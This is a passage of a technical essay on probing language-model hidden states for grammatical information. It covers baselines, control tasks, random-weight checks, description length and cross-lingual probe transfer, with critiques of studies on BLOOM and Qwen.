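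The paper also tests which factors were related to the scores. Language family mattered for both models, but script didn't matter significantly for either. The size of the probing dataset and the amount of pre-training text were related to the scores of BLOOM-1B7 (p = 0.02 and p < 0.01) but not to those of the full model (p = 0.63 and 0.46). The paper calls BLOOM-1B7's scores "highly correlated" with these factors, but it reports only p-values, which don't measure how strong a correlation is. It says every Romance language scored higher than English and attributes this to transfer between related languages. But each language's average covers a different set of features, so English may just have had harder tasks.

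### The start-token problem

The most serious problem is the vector used to represent each sentence. Le Scao and colleagues say they used the hidden state at the start-of-text marker. In a decoder-only model, that vector is the same for every sentence, so the probe could do no better than always choosing the most common value.

Serikov and colleagues designed the framework for encoder models, where the first token is a reasonable choice. The framework can also use the sum or average of all token vectors, but the description in the BLOOM paper suggests that its researchers kept the first-token setting.

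BLOOM's tokenizer doesn't add a start marker by default, so the first position may have held the first token of the sentence, which would give the probe some information. A Spanish sentence that begins with *Los* has a plural noun near the start, while English "The" can come before a singular or plural noun. This might explain why Romance languages scored higher than English, although it wouldn't obviously explain why Urdu scored highest. If the code padded shorter sentences on the left, the first position would usually hold a padding token instead, which is the same for every sentence.

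The high scores for mood and person are consistent with a probe that learned only which value was most common. That alone wouldn't explain why the two models differ, since the most common value is the same for both. The difference could come from training, because ten passes over a small dataset may be too few for the probe to settle on the same answer in both models. This is speculation, but anyone can check the code by running two different sentences through the framework and seeing whether the stored vectors are identical. Until someone does, the study shouldn't count as evidence for or against grammatical features being decodable in BLOOM-1.7B.

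### The structural probe

Number and tense are properties of single words. A structural probe tests whether the vectors also contain the parse tree, which links each word to the one it depends on. In "The cat that chased mice sleeps", the tree has five links, called edges: The–cat, cat–sleeps, cat–chased, that–chased and chased–mice. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of edges on the path between them, which can differ a lot from their distance in the sentence.

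| Pair | Positions apart in the sentence | Edges apart in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| cat – sleeps | 4 | 1 |
| mice – sleeps | 1 | 3 |
| cat – chased | 2 | 1 |
| The – that | 2 | 3 |

The probe is a matrix B that maps hidden states to a space with k dimensions, where squared distances should match distances in the tree:

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ d(i, j).

Here d(i, j) is the number of edges between words i and j. Training adjusts B to reduce the average absolute difference between the two sides over all pairs of words in the training sentences. For BLOOM-1.7B, the probe has 131,072 parameters when k = 64 and about 4.2 million when k = 2,048. In both cases it has far more capacity than a logistic regression for grammatical number.

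The distance is squared because, if every edge of the tree has its own direction at right angles to the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of edges between them. For example, "cat" can be at the origin, with "The", "sleeps" and "chased" each one unit away in a different direction. The words "that" and "mice" are then each one unit from "chased", in a fourth and a fifth direction. The path from "sleeps" to "mice" covers one unit in each of three perpendicular directions, so the ordinary distance is √3 and the squared distance is 3, the number of edges in the path.

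To score the probe, the researcher turns its distances back into a tree by linking the closest pair of words first, then the next closest, and skipping any link that would close a loop. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of the correct edges that this recovers:

UUAS = (correct edges recovered) / (edges in the annotated tree).

Perfect distances score 5/5 in the example. If the probe places "mice" and "sleeps" only 0.8 apart instead of 3, perhaps because they are adjacent, the spanning tree links them first. One of the correct edges would then close a loop, so it is left out and the score drops to 4/5. Linking every word to the next one, without a model, scores 3/5, so a structural probe needs this baseline too.

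The method comes from a 2019 study by Hewitt and Manning. According to Oliver's Notes, an online collection of research notes, their probe reached a UUAS of 79.8% at layer 7 of the smaller BERT model and 82.5% at layer 15 of the larger one, on English text from the Penn Treebank. Word position, adjacency and associations between particular words may help a probe recover a tree, according to the same notes. The UUAS also doesn't measure direction or grammatical roles, so a perfect score for "Dogs chase cats" wouldn't show that the vectors encode which animal does the chasing.

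In 2020, Chi, Hewitt and Manning applied the method to multilingual BERT. They recovered tree distances in languages other than English, from roughly the same parts of the vector space in each language. They also found that the differences between the vectors of linked words formed clusters that mostly matched the relations in Universal Dependencies, such as subject and object, even though the method hadn't used those labels.

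These results don't carry over directly to BLOOM or Qwen2, because no structural probe can be perfect on a decoder-only model. In "She knows the man", "man" is the object of "knows", so the two words are one edge apart. In "She knows the man left", "man" is the subject of "left", which depends on "knows", so they are two edges apart. But the vectors of "knows" and "man" are identical in both sentences, because the model can't use later words when computing them. The probe therefore gives the same distance for both sentences and must be wrong on at least one. If BLOOM has a lower UUAS than BERT, this limit could be part of the reason.

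*An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees* describes a method that extracts dependency trees, including grammatical roles, from a model's attention scores. It doesn't train another network, so it avoids the worry that a large probe has learned the grammar itself. But because it uses attention scores, it can't replace a structural probe for questions about hidden states.

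### Which layers contain what

For several years, the standard account came from BERT. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) found that linguistic information appears in the model's layers in roughly the order in which older language software processed it: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). *Derivational Probing* (2025) reports a similar progression within syntax, also in BERT. Small structures, such as a noun with its dependents, emerge in the lower layers and combine into the structure of the whole sentence in higher layers.

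Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) dispute how much depth explains. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, they used a probe that also accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and found regularities stronger than those associated with depth. Multilingual results don't suggest a single grammar layer either. When Serikov and colleagues probed the 12-layer multilingual BERT, number scored highest at layer 3, pronoun type at layer 6, and the average of all features at layer 5.

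More recently, in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from the original BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. They trained one probe to predict a word's inflection from its vector and another to predict its lexeme, meaning the underlying word. For "walked", the inflection is past tense and the lexeme is *walk*.

Inflection was linearly decodable at every layer across models and languages. Word identity was easy to decode in the early layers but harder in later ones. Li and Subramani suggest that models retain inflectional features because these constrain what can come next, and lose word identity in forming compact vectors that help with prediction. This seems plausible for a decoder-only model, whose last layers are used to predict the next word rather than represent the current one.

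Part of the gap could come from the tasks, as they acknowledge. An inflection probe chooses among a handful of values, while a lexeme probe chooses among a very large number, many of them rare. Even in early layers, the lexeme probe scored barely higher than on a control task with arbitrary labels, which suggests that it was mostly memorising. They also represented each word by its last token, which may make early scores for word identity too low for words that the tokenizer splits, but can't explain why the scores fall in later layers.

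Li and Subramani also tracked OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B across their public training checkpoints. The models' representation of inflection stabilized early in training, while their representation of word identity kept changing.

These results make it unlikely that grammar disappears in the later layers of models like BLOOM-1.7B. Qwen2.5 is the generation after Qwen2, so inflection is probably decodable throughout Qwen2 as well. The prediction is less certain for BLOOM-1.7B, but testing it would take little compute, using word-level probes at all 25 sets of hidden states, including those Kakarla and colleagues considered degraded.

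Even then, we couldn't infer much about harder kinds of grammar from success with number or tense. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformers and found that researchers had concentrated on English, on BERT and on properties that are easy to test, such as part of speech and agreement. Models did well on these properties, but results were weaker and more variable where syntax interacts with meaning, for example in working out which noun "herself" refers to, or in linking "what" to "bought" in "What did she say he bought?".

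## Checking that the probe is not doing the work

A probe can predict a grammatical property well for several reasons. *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara's review of probing research, treats high accuracy as a sign that the model encodes the property. The probe may instead have learned the task from its labelled examples, using the hidden states only to tell which word is which. The text may also contain a cue, such as a word that occurs only in questions, that lets any classifier find the answer without a language model.

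### Majority-class and surface baselines

The easiest check is to compare the probe with a majority-class baseline, which always chooses the most common label. But a probe that beats this baseline may still be relying on a cue in the text.

To test for such cues, the researcher trains a surface baseline, a classifier that gets only word or token counts. A common version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to tokens that occur in few sentences. If the baseline scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond which words are present. This comparison is useful only if the baseline works, and the count baselines in Le Scao and colleagues' study of BLOOM often scored below random guessing.

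In *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, Kokot and Poelman (2025) ran this comparison in seven languages. The task was to separate yes-or-no questions from questions such as "Who left?". They probed each of the 12 layers of Glot500-m, an encoder model covering 511 languages, and trained two kinds of classifier on TF-IDF counts. The table gives results for the better count classifier and the best layer's probe.

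| Language | Token counts (%) | Probe (%) | Probe's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 64.1 | 82.6 | 18.5 |
| English | 83.6 | 97.3 | 13.7 |
| Indonesian | 67.3 | 80.9 | 13.6 |
| Russian | 86.4 | 97.3 | 10.9 |
| Finnish | 87.2 | 94.5 | 7.3 |
| Korean | 73.6 | 76.4 | 2.8 |
| Arabic | 97.4 | 85.7 | −11.7 |

Arabic marks yes-or-no questions with a separate word, *hal*, and Kokot and Poelman suggest that this is why counting tokens works so well there. Russian also has a question particle, but the probe easily outperforms token counting there, so an explicit marker isn't enough to predict the result. The probe's lead in Korean is about four test questions, if the test set is 15% of the data as the study describes. Choosing the best of 12 layers could account for that.

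Even the large Japanese lead doesn't prove that the model uses context. Japanese questions of both kinds can end in *ka*, but a word such as *itsu* ("when") still shows which kind a question is. The count classifier had to learn each such word separately from only about 930 training questions. Glot500-m may already give question words similar vectors, which would help a probe even if those vectors held no information about the rest of the sentence. Probing layer 0 would show how much of the lead comes from the vectors of individual words.

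When a study pools several languages, a probe can use the language of a sentence as a cue to the property being tested. Holmström and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify which of ten languages a word was in with at least 96% accuracy, at every layer of every model they tested, including BLOOM and Qwen3. Suppose a researcher pools equal numbers of English and Hindi sentences, and 80% of the English ones but only 20% of the Hindi ones are in the past tense. A probe that detects only the language can label every English sentence as past and every Hindi sentence as not past, and it will be right 80% of the time, while the majority-class baseline is 50%.

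The researcher can detect this by shuffling the labels within each language and retraining the probe. Each language keeps its share of past-tense labels, so a probe that relies on the language still scores about 80%. Only the amount by which the score with the true labels exceeds the shuffled score can count as evidence about tense.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to position. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the researchers created controls by shuffling the labels within each position, which preserves that pattern. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

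### The same network with random weights

Even an untrained network can produce vectors that a probe can use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe using vectors from a BERT model with random weights classified the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with better-than-trivial accuracy. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon.

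This works because random layers still give different words different vectors and mix in information from neighbouring words. A probe can learn from its own training data which words are usually nouns and that a noun often follows "the".

The standard check is to train the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, did this with ELMo, a 2018 LSTM model. They kept its trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. The table shows accuracy for the word vectors and for the first layer above them.

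| Task | Word vectors alone (%) | Random layer (%) | Trained layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Dependency label | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |

For parts of speech, a probe scores 6.5 points higher on the trained layer than on the word vectors, and a random layer provides 4.4 of those points, or about two-thirds. For types of phrase, the random layer provides only 16% of the gain. The probe's score of 97.8% on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence of learned grammar than its score of 86.4% on phrases.

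A researcher could run this check on BLOOM-1.7B in two ways. Randomising the 24 layers while keeping the trained embeddings shows what those layers learned, and randomising everything shows what training contributed overall. Both need several random seeds, because a single random network may be unusually good or bad. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends comparisons with partly trained checkpoints, which show when in training a property becomes decodable.

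Testing many layers and features also risks false positives. A study of 25 layers, 8 languages and 5 features makes 1,000 comparisons. If no real effect exists, about 50 of them will pass the usual 5% significance test, so the study has to correct for the number of tests.

If a probe scores higher on a trained model than on a copy with random weights, the trained model has learned something that helps the probe. But we still don't know how much of either score comes from the probe memorising words.

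### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure memorisation directly. For part-of-speech tagging, they give each distinct word a random tag and use it wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always be a verb and "the" always an adjective. The random tags are about as common as the real ones. Nothing about grammar helps with this control task, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define

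selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The experiments tested probes on ELMo's first layer, using about 40,000 English training sentences and 45 tags. Some probes had hidden layers, which are intermediate steps that let a probe draw curved boundaries.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
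| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probes gain 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so almost all their extra capacity goes into memorising. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, so using one doesn't prevent memorisation. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, but it didn't reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layers did, and it barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

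Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise. Likewise, an accuracy peak in BLOOM-1.7B's early layers might show where words are easiest to identify, not where the model represents grammar best.

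A control task is informative only if the same words occur in training and testing. If the researcher splits the data by lemma, the probe is not trained on the test words' random tags, so it can do no better than chance on them. A low control score then gives no further information about the probe. Splitting by lemma and running a control task are two ways of dealing with the same problem.

This also complicates comparisons between languages. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task for part-of-speech tagging in the same way, with one random tag for each distinct word. A language whose words take many forms will usually have more unseen forms in its test set, which lowers control accuracy and raises selectivity regardless of what the model has learned. Researchers should therefore report, for each language, the share of test words that occur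 in the training data.

Some studies use a weaker control but describe it in similar terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, defines a control task as random labels for inputs, without requiring a word to keep its label. Kokot and Poelman shuffle labels between sentences and divide the difference between task and control accuracy by the control accuracy, so their selectivity of 0.95 for English isn't comparable with Hewitt and Liang's 26.0. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffling the labels of a three-way task reduced average accuracy to 33.2%, almost chance. This check can catch mistakes such as choosing the best layer on the test set, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, because even a probe that memorises every word will fail when the labels follow no rule.

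Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its vectors. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective method in the study. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags can only come from the probe, since the hidden states contain the word's identity, and the word determines the tag.

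### Can hidden states contain more than the text?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of preferring weak probes. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is how much the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the entropy of the label T, the average number of bits needed to state it. This entropy is 1 bit if singular and plural are equally common. H(T | R) is the entropy that remains once we know the hidden state R.

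The model computes R from the sentence S, and processing can lose information about a label but can't add any. This gives the data-processing inequality:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

Hidden states therefore can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If every sentence gets different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much, because in principle someone could reconstruct the sentence from them. This is also true with random weights, so we would learn about the language and not about BERT by asking how much grammatical information BERT's vectors contain.

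The limit is tighter for a single token's vector in a decoder-only model such as BLOOM, because S is then only the text up to that token.

Pimentel and colleagues also show why they want strong probes. If L is the probe's average loss in bits on the test data, then

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − L,

apart from sampling error. A better probe has a lower L and gives a closer estimate. They conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. In their view there is no real difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure in the vectors and one that learns the task from them. They also ask why researchers should penalise memorisation, since people have to memorise words to learn a language.

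Their experiments compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In English, part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe 0.39, so context added 0.16 bits of information. In Tamil, the BERT probe left more uncertainty than the fastText probe, 0.58 bits against 0.47. BERT's vectors also identify the word, so in theory this can't happen, but with only 6,329 training words the probe couldn't extract everything the vectors contained. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It did better on dependency labels in all eleven, by at most 12% of the label entropy.

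The Tamil result suggests the best reply to their argument. An encrypted copy of a sentence contains the same information as the original, but we wouldn't say that the encryption program had learned grammar. Most researchers want to know whether the model has put the information into a form that is easy to extract, since later layers also have to extract it with a limited number of operations. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Their inequality is correct, but it is about how much information a representation contains, not how easily that information can be extracted.

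*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the vectors are equivalent as controls. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes training probes of many sizes and reporting the best accuracy at each level of complexity. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes another approach, fixing the family of probes in advance and measuring what the vectors add to a baseline for that family.

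### Description length: how easy is the information to extract?

Voita and Titov measure ease of extraction by how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. They call this description-length probing. In the version that is simplest to run, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels remain. The total is

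L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K the number of possible labels, and pᵢ the probability from a probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns quickly from few examples gives a short code.

Suppose 800 nouns are either singular or plural, and the researcher divides them into four blocks. The figures for the two models are invented.

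| Block | Nouns | Model A, bits per label | Model A, total | Model B, bits per label | Model B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 | 40 |
| All | 800 | – | 220 | – | 350 |

By the last block, the two probes are equally good, so an ordinary test after training would show no difference. But encoding the labels takes 350 bits with model B's vectors and only 220 with model A's, because grammatical number is easier to learn from model A's. Without a probe, the labels would take 800 bits.

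Description length gave clearer results than accuracy on ELMo. At layer 0, a large probe scored 96.3% on random tags and 93.7% on real ones. This is possible because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on context, which layer 0 doesn't have. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, and the real ones took 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at layer 0 ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. Description length also separated trained layers from random ones more clearly. For types of phrase, the first trained layer needed 570 kilobits and its random counterpart needed 1,081.

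Description length depends on the number of examples and labels, so it isn't directly comparable between treebanks of different sizes. Comparing models such as BLOOM-1.7B and Qwen2-1.5B is also harder because their vectors have different numbers of dimensions, and a probe with more weights may need more examples. A short description length doesn't rule out surface cues either, because a cue that makes the labels easy to predict also shortens it.

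### Replacing the content words

A probe can infer a sentence's structure from the meanings of its words. In "The dogs chased the cat", it could connect "dogs" with "chased" because dogs often chase things, without any information about grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) tests for this with invented words, in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The sentence above might become "The blims snarped the dorf", which keeps its parse tree but loses most of its meaning.

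They took the English test sentences from a Universal Dependencies treebank and replaced words with invented ones that had matching endings and parts of speech, using 1,361 invented words in all, with forms that had different endings counted separately. They trained two probes on representations of ordinary sentences from BERT, RoBERTa (a later encoder model) and GPT-2 (a decoder-only model), then tested them on both versions of the test sentences. They scored the structural probe by how well its distances ranked pairs of words by their distance in the tree. They scored the perceptron probe, which learns to recover the tree itself, by UUAS, the share of correct edges recovered.

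The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. With BERT, it remained 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined fastText vectors with word positions. The structural probe did worse. With it, BERT's lead over a baseline that guesses the most common tree for each sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

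Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that these probes rely partly on meaning, so the probes' scores on ordinary text shouldn't count as evidence about syntax alone. They don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes may be at fault. A fairer test would also train the probes on invented words, but the researchers didn't have enough of these words.

Tokenizers often split invented words into unfamiliar pieces, so some of the fall may come from worse vectors rather than from the loss of semantic clues. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by replacing each content word with another real word that occurs in the same grammatical context elsewhere in the treebank, and adjusting its form to fit. It does this for Arabic, English, French, German and Russian.

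The results are more encouraging because the probes kept most of their performance, although their scores fell. Scores fell more for autoregressive models, the type that includes BLOOM and Qwen2. They also fell more for finding which words are linked than for naming the relation. Native speakers judged only 73% of the German replacement sentences and 78% of the English ones grammatical. The Arabic, English and French versions would suit BLOOM-1.7B, which was trained on all three languages.

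### Matching the warning sign to the check

| Warning sign | Check | Result that confirms the problem |
|---|---|---|
| One label is much more common than the others | Majority-class baseline | It scores nearly as well as the probe |
| A particular word or ending gives away the label | Classifier on token counts | It matches or beats the probe |
| The data mix languages with different label frequencies | Shuffle labels within each language | The score barely falls |
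| The score is already high at layer 0 | Same architecture with random weights | The random network scores nearly as well |
| The same words occur in training and test data | Control task, or a split by lemma | The probe learns random tags, or its score drops after the split |
| A larger probe scores slightly higher than a linear one | Compare their selectivity | The larger probe gains more on random tags |
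| Two layers or models have almost equal accuracy | Description length | One needs many more bits |
| Word meanings make the sentence structure easy to guess | Replace the content words | The probe's lead over simple baselines shrinks |
| The researcher chose the best of many layers | Shuffle all labels and repeat the selection | The score is above chance |

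## Comparing languages fairly, and testing whether they share an encoding

A probe can pass every control in both English and Tamil and still give a misleading comparison of the two languages. The controls test whether a score reflects the hidden states, but not whether the probe had equally good data in both languages.

### Why a lower score may not mean poorer knowledge

Tokenizers split words into more pieces in some languages than in others, and words in several pieces may be harder to probe. Suppose a probe is right on 95% of one-token words and 85% of longer ones, in both English and Tamil. If 90% of the English words and 30% of the Tamil words are single tokens, the probe scores 94% in English and 88% in Tamil, a gap due entirely to how the words are split. Researchers should compare words with the same number of tokens across languages. They should also match word frequency, because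 a language's one-token words are usually its most common.

Translation errors lower scores by an amount we can estimate. If translation garbles a share g of the sentences so badly that they no longer bear on the label, a probe with accuracy a on clean text will score about

a(1 − g) + g/2

on a balanced two-way task. With a = 0.98 and one sentence in five garbled, the score is 0.88. To estimate the damage, a researcher can translate the English sentences into Tamil and back, then probe the resulting English. The language is the same as before, so any fall in the score comes from translation. Two translations usually do more damage than one, so this gives a rough upper limit.

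In the study by BLOOM's builders, BLOOM-1B7's scores were related to the size of the probing dataset (p = 0.02), so the ranking of languages may partly reflect how many sentences annotators had labelled. Drawing the same number of examples in every language, repeating the draw several times and averaging the scores corrects for this.

The Parallel Universal Dependencies treebanks make this easier because they contain the same 1,000 news and Wikipedia sentences in each of 21 languages, with grammatical annotation. *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Basirat, 2025) used them to study BLOOM, which was trained on eight of the languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish. The word count varies from about 15,000 in Finnish to 28,000 in Japanese, so a researcher should equalise the number of labelled words rather than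 sentences.

Languages also have different features to predict. English nouns are singular or plural, but Arabic nouns can also be dual, which makes number a three-way task. The cleanest remedy is to compare only the features and values that both languages have. When that would leave out too much, Basirat uses a measure that adjusts for how uncertain the labels were to begin with:

normalised usable information = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y),

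where Y is the label, X the hidden state and H the entropy, with H(Y | X) estimated by the probe. If a probe leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty, it scores 0.80 when two values are equally common and 0.87 when three are. This puts the tasks on one scale, but it doesn't make them equally hard.

### Scores below chance in a study of 16 languages

Li and colleagues ran their probes for true and false statements about cities on two of Google's Gemma models and three models from Qwen1.5, the generation before Qwen2. The table gives the probes' accuracy for some of the 16 languages.

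| Language | Qwen-0.5B | Qwen-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Russian | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Turkmen | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Hawaiian | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Burmese | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Tamil | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.70 |

The study concludes that high-resource languages consistently get higher accuracy, and that accuracy in low-resource languages hardly improves in deeper layers. But 22 of its 45 scores for low-resource languages are below 0.5. A probe that finds nothing should score about 0.5 on a balanced two-way task, so something else must be pushing these scores down.

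The lowest scores are too far below 0.5 to be bad luck. The researchers tested each probe on 20% of 1,496 statements, or about 299. At that size, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.03, so Tamil's 0.39 is nearly four standard errors below chance and Burmese's 0.33 nearly six. Garbled translations can't explain these scores either, because by the formula above, garbling only pulls a good score down towards 0.5.

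Class balance can explain a small part. If 60% of all the statements were true, a probe that had learned nothing would always answer "true" and score about 0.6. If exactly half were true but a random split put slightly more of the true ones in the test set, the training set would have slightly more false ones. A probe that always gave the more common training label would then score below 0.5. For a split of this size, this typically lowers the score by only two or three points. Li and colleagues don't report the class balance of either set.

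A likelier cause is the way true and false statements were divided. Suppose the dataset contains a true and a false statement about each city, such as "The city of Lyon is in France" and "The city of Lyon is in Peru". A random split will often put one in training and the other in the test set. If the probe can't detect truth, it may memorise that statements about Lyon are true, and then it will get the false one wrong. With an 80:20 split, about 80% of test statements have their partner in the training set. If the probe relies on its memory of the city for a share q of these and guesses otherwise, its expected accuracy is

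0.5 − 0.4q.

An accuracy of 0.39 requires a q of only about 0.28. This much memorisation is plausible, because Qwen-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and the probe had only about 1,197 training statements. In English, the information about truth may be clear enough for the probe to use it instead of memorising.

This explanation is only a possibility, since Li and colleagues don't say whether they kept such pairs together. A researcher could easily test it by counting the true and false statements on each side of the split, putting all statements about a city on the same side, and repeating with several random splits. If separating the pairs was the problem, the scores below 0.5 should rise to about 0.5 or higher.

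Until then, we shouldn't use the low scores to rank languages. A score of 0.39 on a two-way task becomes 0.61 if we reverse every answer, so Qwen-7B's score in Tamil isn't evidence that its hidden states contain less information in Tamil than in Burmese.

Some of the gap between languages is probably real, but script may explain it better than resources do. In Qwen-7B, the six low-resource languages written in Indian scripts or the related Burmese script all score 0.50 or less. The other three low-resource languages, which use Latin or Cyrillic letters, score 0.65 to 0.67. The statements depend on city names, which often keep their English spelling in Latin-script languages. A model may recognise "Lyon" in a Hawaiian sentence it otherwise handles badly, but not recognise the name in Tamil letters.

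The prompts also differed in meaning across languages. Each statement followed an instruction to judge whether it was positive or negative, and this instruction was translated into the other languages with Google Translate. The French version is accurate, but the Tamil one reads roughly as an instruction to assess whether a "testimony" is "honest", and the Hawaiian one is an instruction to argue about whether the statement is good. These differences could change the last token's hidden state, which the researchers probed.

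### Probe transfer

Two languages can have similar probe scores without sharing an encoding. If separate probes for grammatical number reach 95% in both English and Hindi, number is decodable in both languages, but it could lie along different directions in each. Probe transfer is a stronger test, in which the researcher fits a probe on hidden states from English and tests it on Hindi without refitting. Unlike zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, this leaves the language model unchanged.

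The next table shows what can happen with two-dimensional vectors. The English probe classifies a noun as plural if the first number in its vector is above 0.

| Language | Singular | Plural | Own probe | English probe | English probe after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same direction, but shifted | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 100% | 50% | 100% |
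| Different direction | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Probes trained and tested on the same language give the same results for all three languages. In the second row, the English probe classifies every noun as plural because all the vectors lie on one side of its boundary. Centring by language fixes this, but it can't fix the third row, where the encoding is different. A study should therefore report transfer both with and without centring.

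If the average vectors of two languages differ by Δ, their average scores on a probe with weights w differ by w · Δ. Even a large Δ doesn't shift the scores if it is at right angles to w.

Comparing the weights of separately trained probes can't replace the transfer test, because a low cosine between them doesn't show that the encodings differ. Suppose singular nouns are at (−1, −1) and plural ones at (1, 1) in both languages. One probe may use only the first number and the other only the second. Their weights are then at right angles, yet each probe works perfectly on the other language. Li and colleagues compared weights in this way for hotel opinions in Qwen-1.8B. The weights for German and French had cosines above 0.6 with the English ones across most layers, while those for low-resource languages typically stayed below 0.3. Those low cosines don't show that the model encodes opinions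 differently in low-resource languages. Probes that perform at chance are an even worse basis for comparison, because their weights mostly fit noise.

Successful transfer has simpler explanations too. An English probe for parts of speech can label digits and full stops correctly in French at layer 0, because the tokens are the same. The baselines for a single language therefore apply here as well, particularly layer 0 and a network with random weights. The transfer score also needs a comparison with what was achievable in the target language:

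(transfer accuracy − chance) / (accuracy of the target language's own probe − chance).

For BLOOM-1.7B, a researcher could run this test on grammatical number with the parallel treebanks, using six of the eight languages BLOOM was trained on. The other two, Chinese and Indonesian, mostly leave number unmarked on nouns. The researcher would exclude Arabic duals, take equal numbers of singular and plural nouns in each language, and keep all forms of a noun on the same side of the train-test split. Translations of a sentence should also stay on one side, so that the probe can't benefit from training on the same content in another language. Testing each language's probe on all six languages gives a six-by-six table for each of the 25 sets of hidden states.

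### Grammaticality across six languages

Li and Kim (2026) applied probe transfer to a broader property, whether a sentence is grammatical at all. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, they tested 25 models in English, then five of them in German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese.

Their probe is simpler than a logistic regression. It takes the average vector of grammatical sentences and subtracts the average vector of ungrammatical ones:

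θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical).

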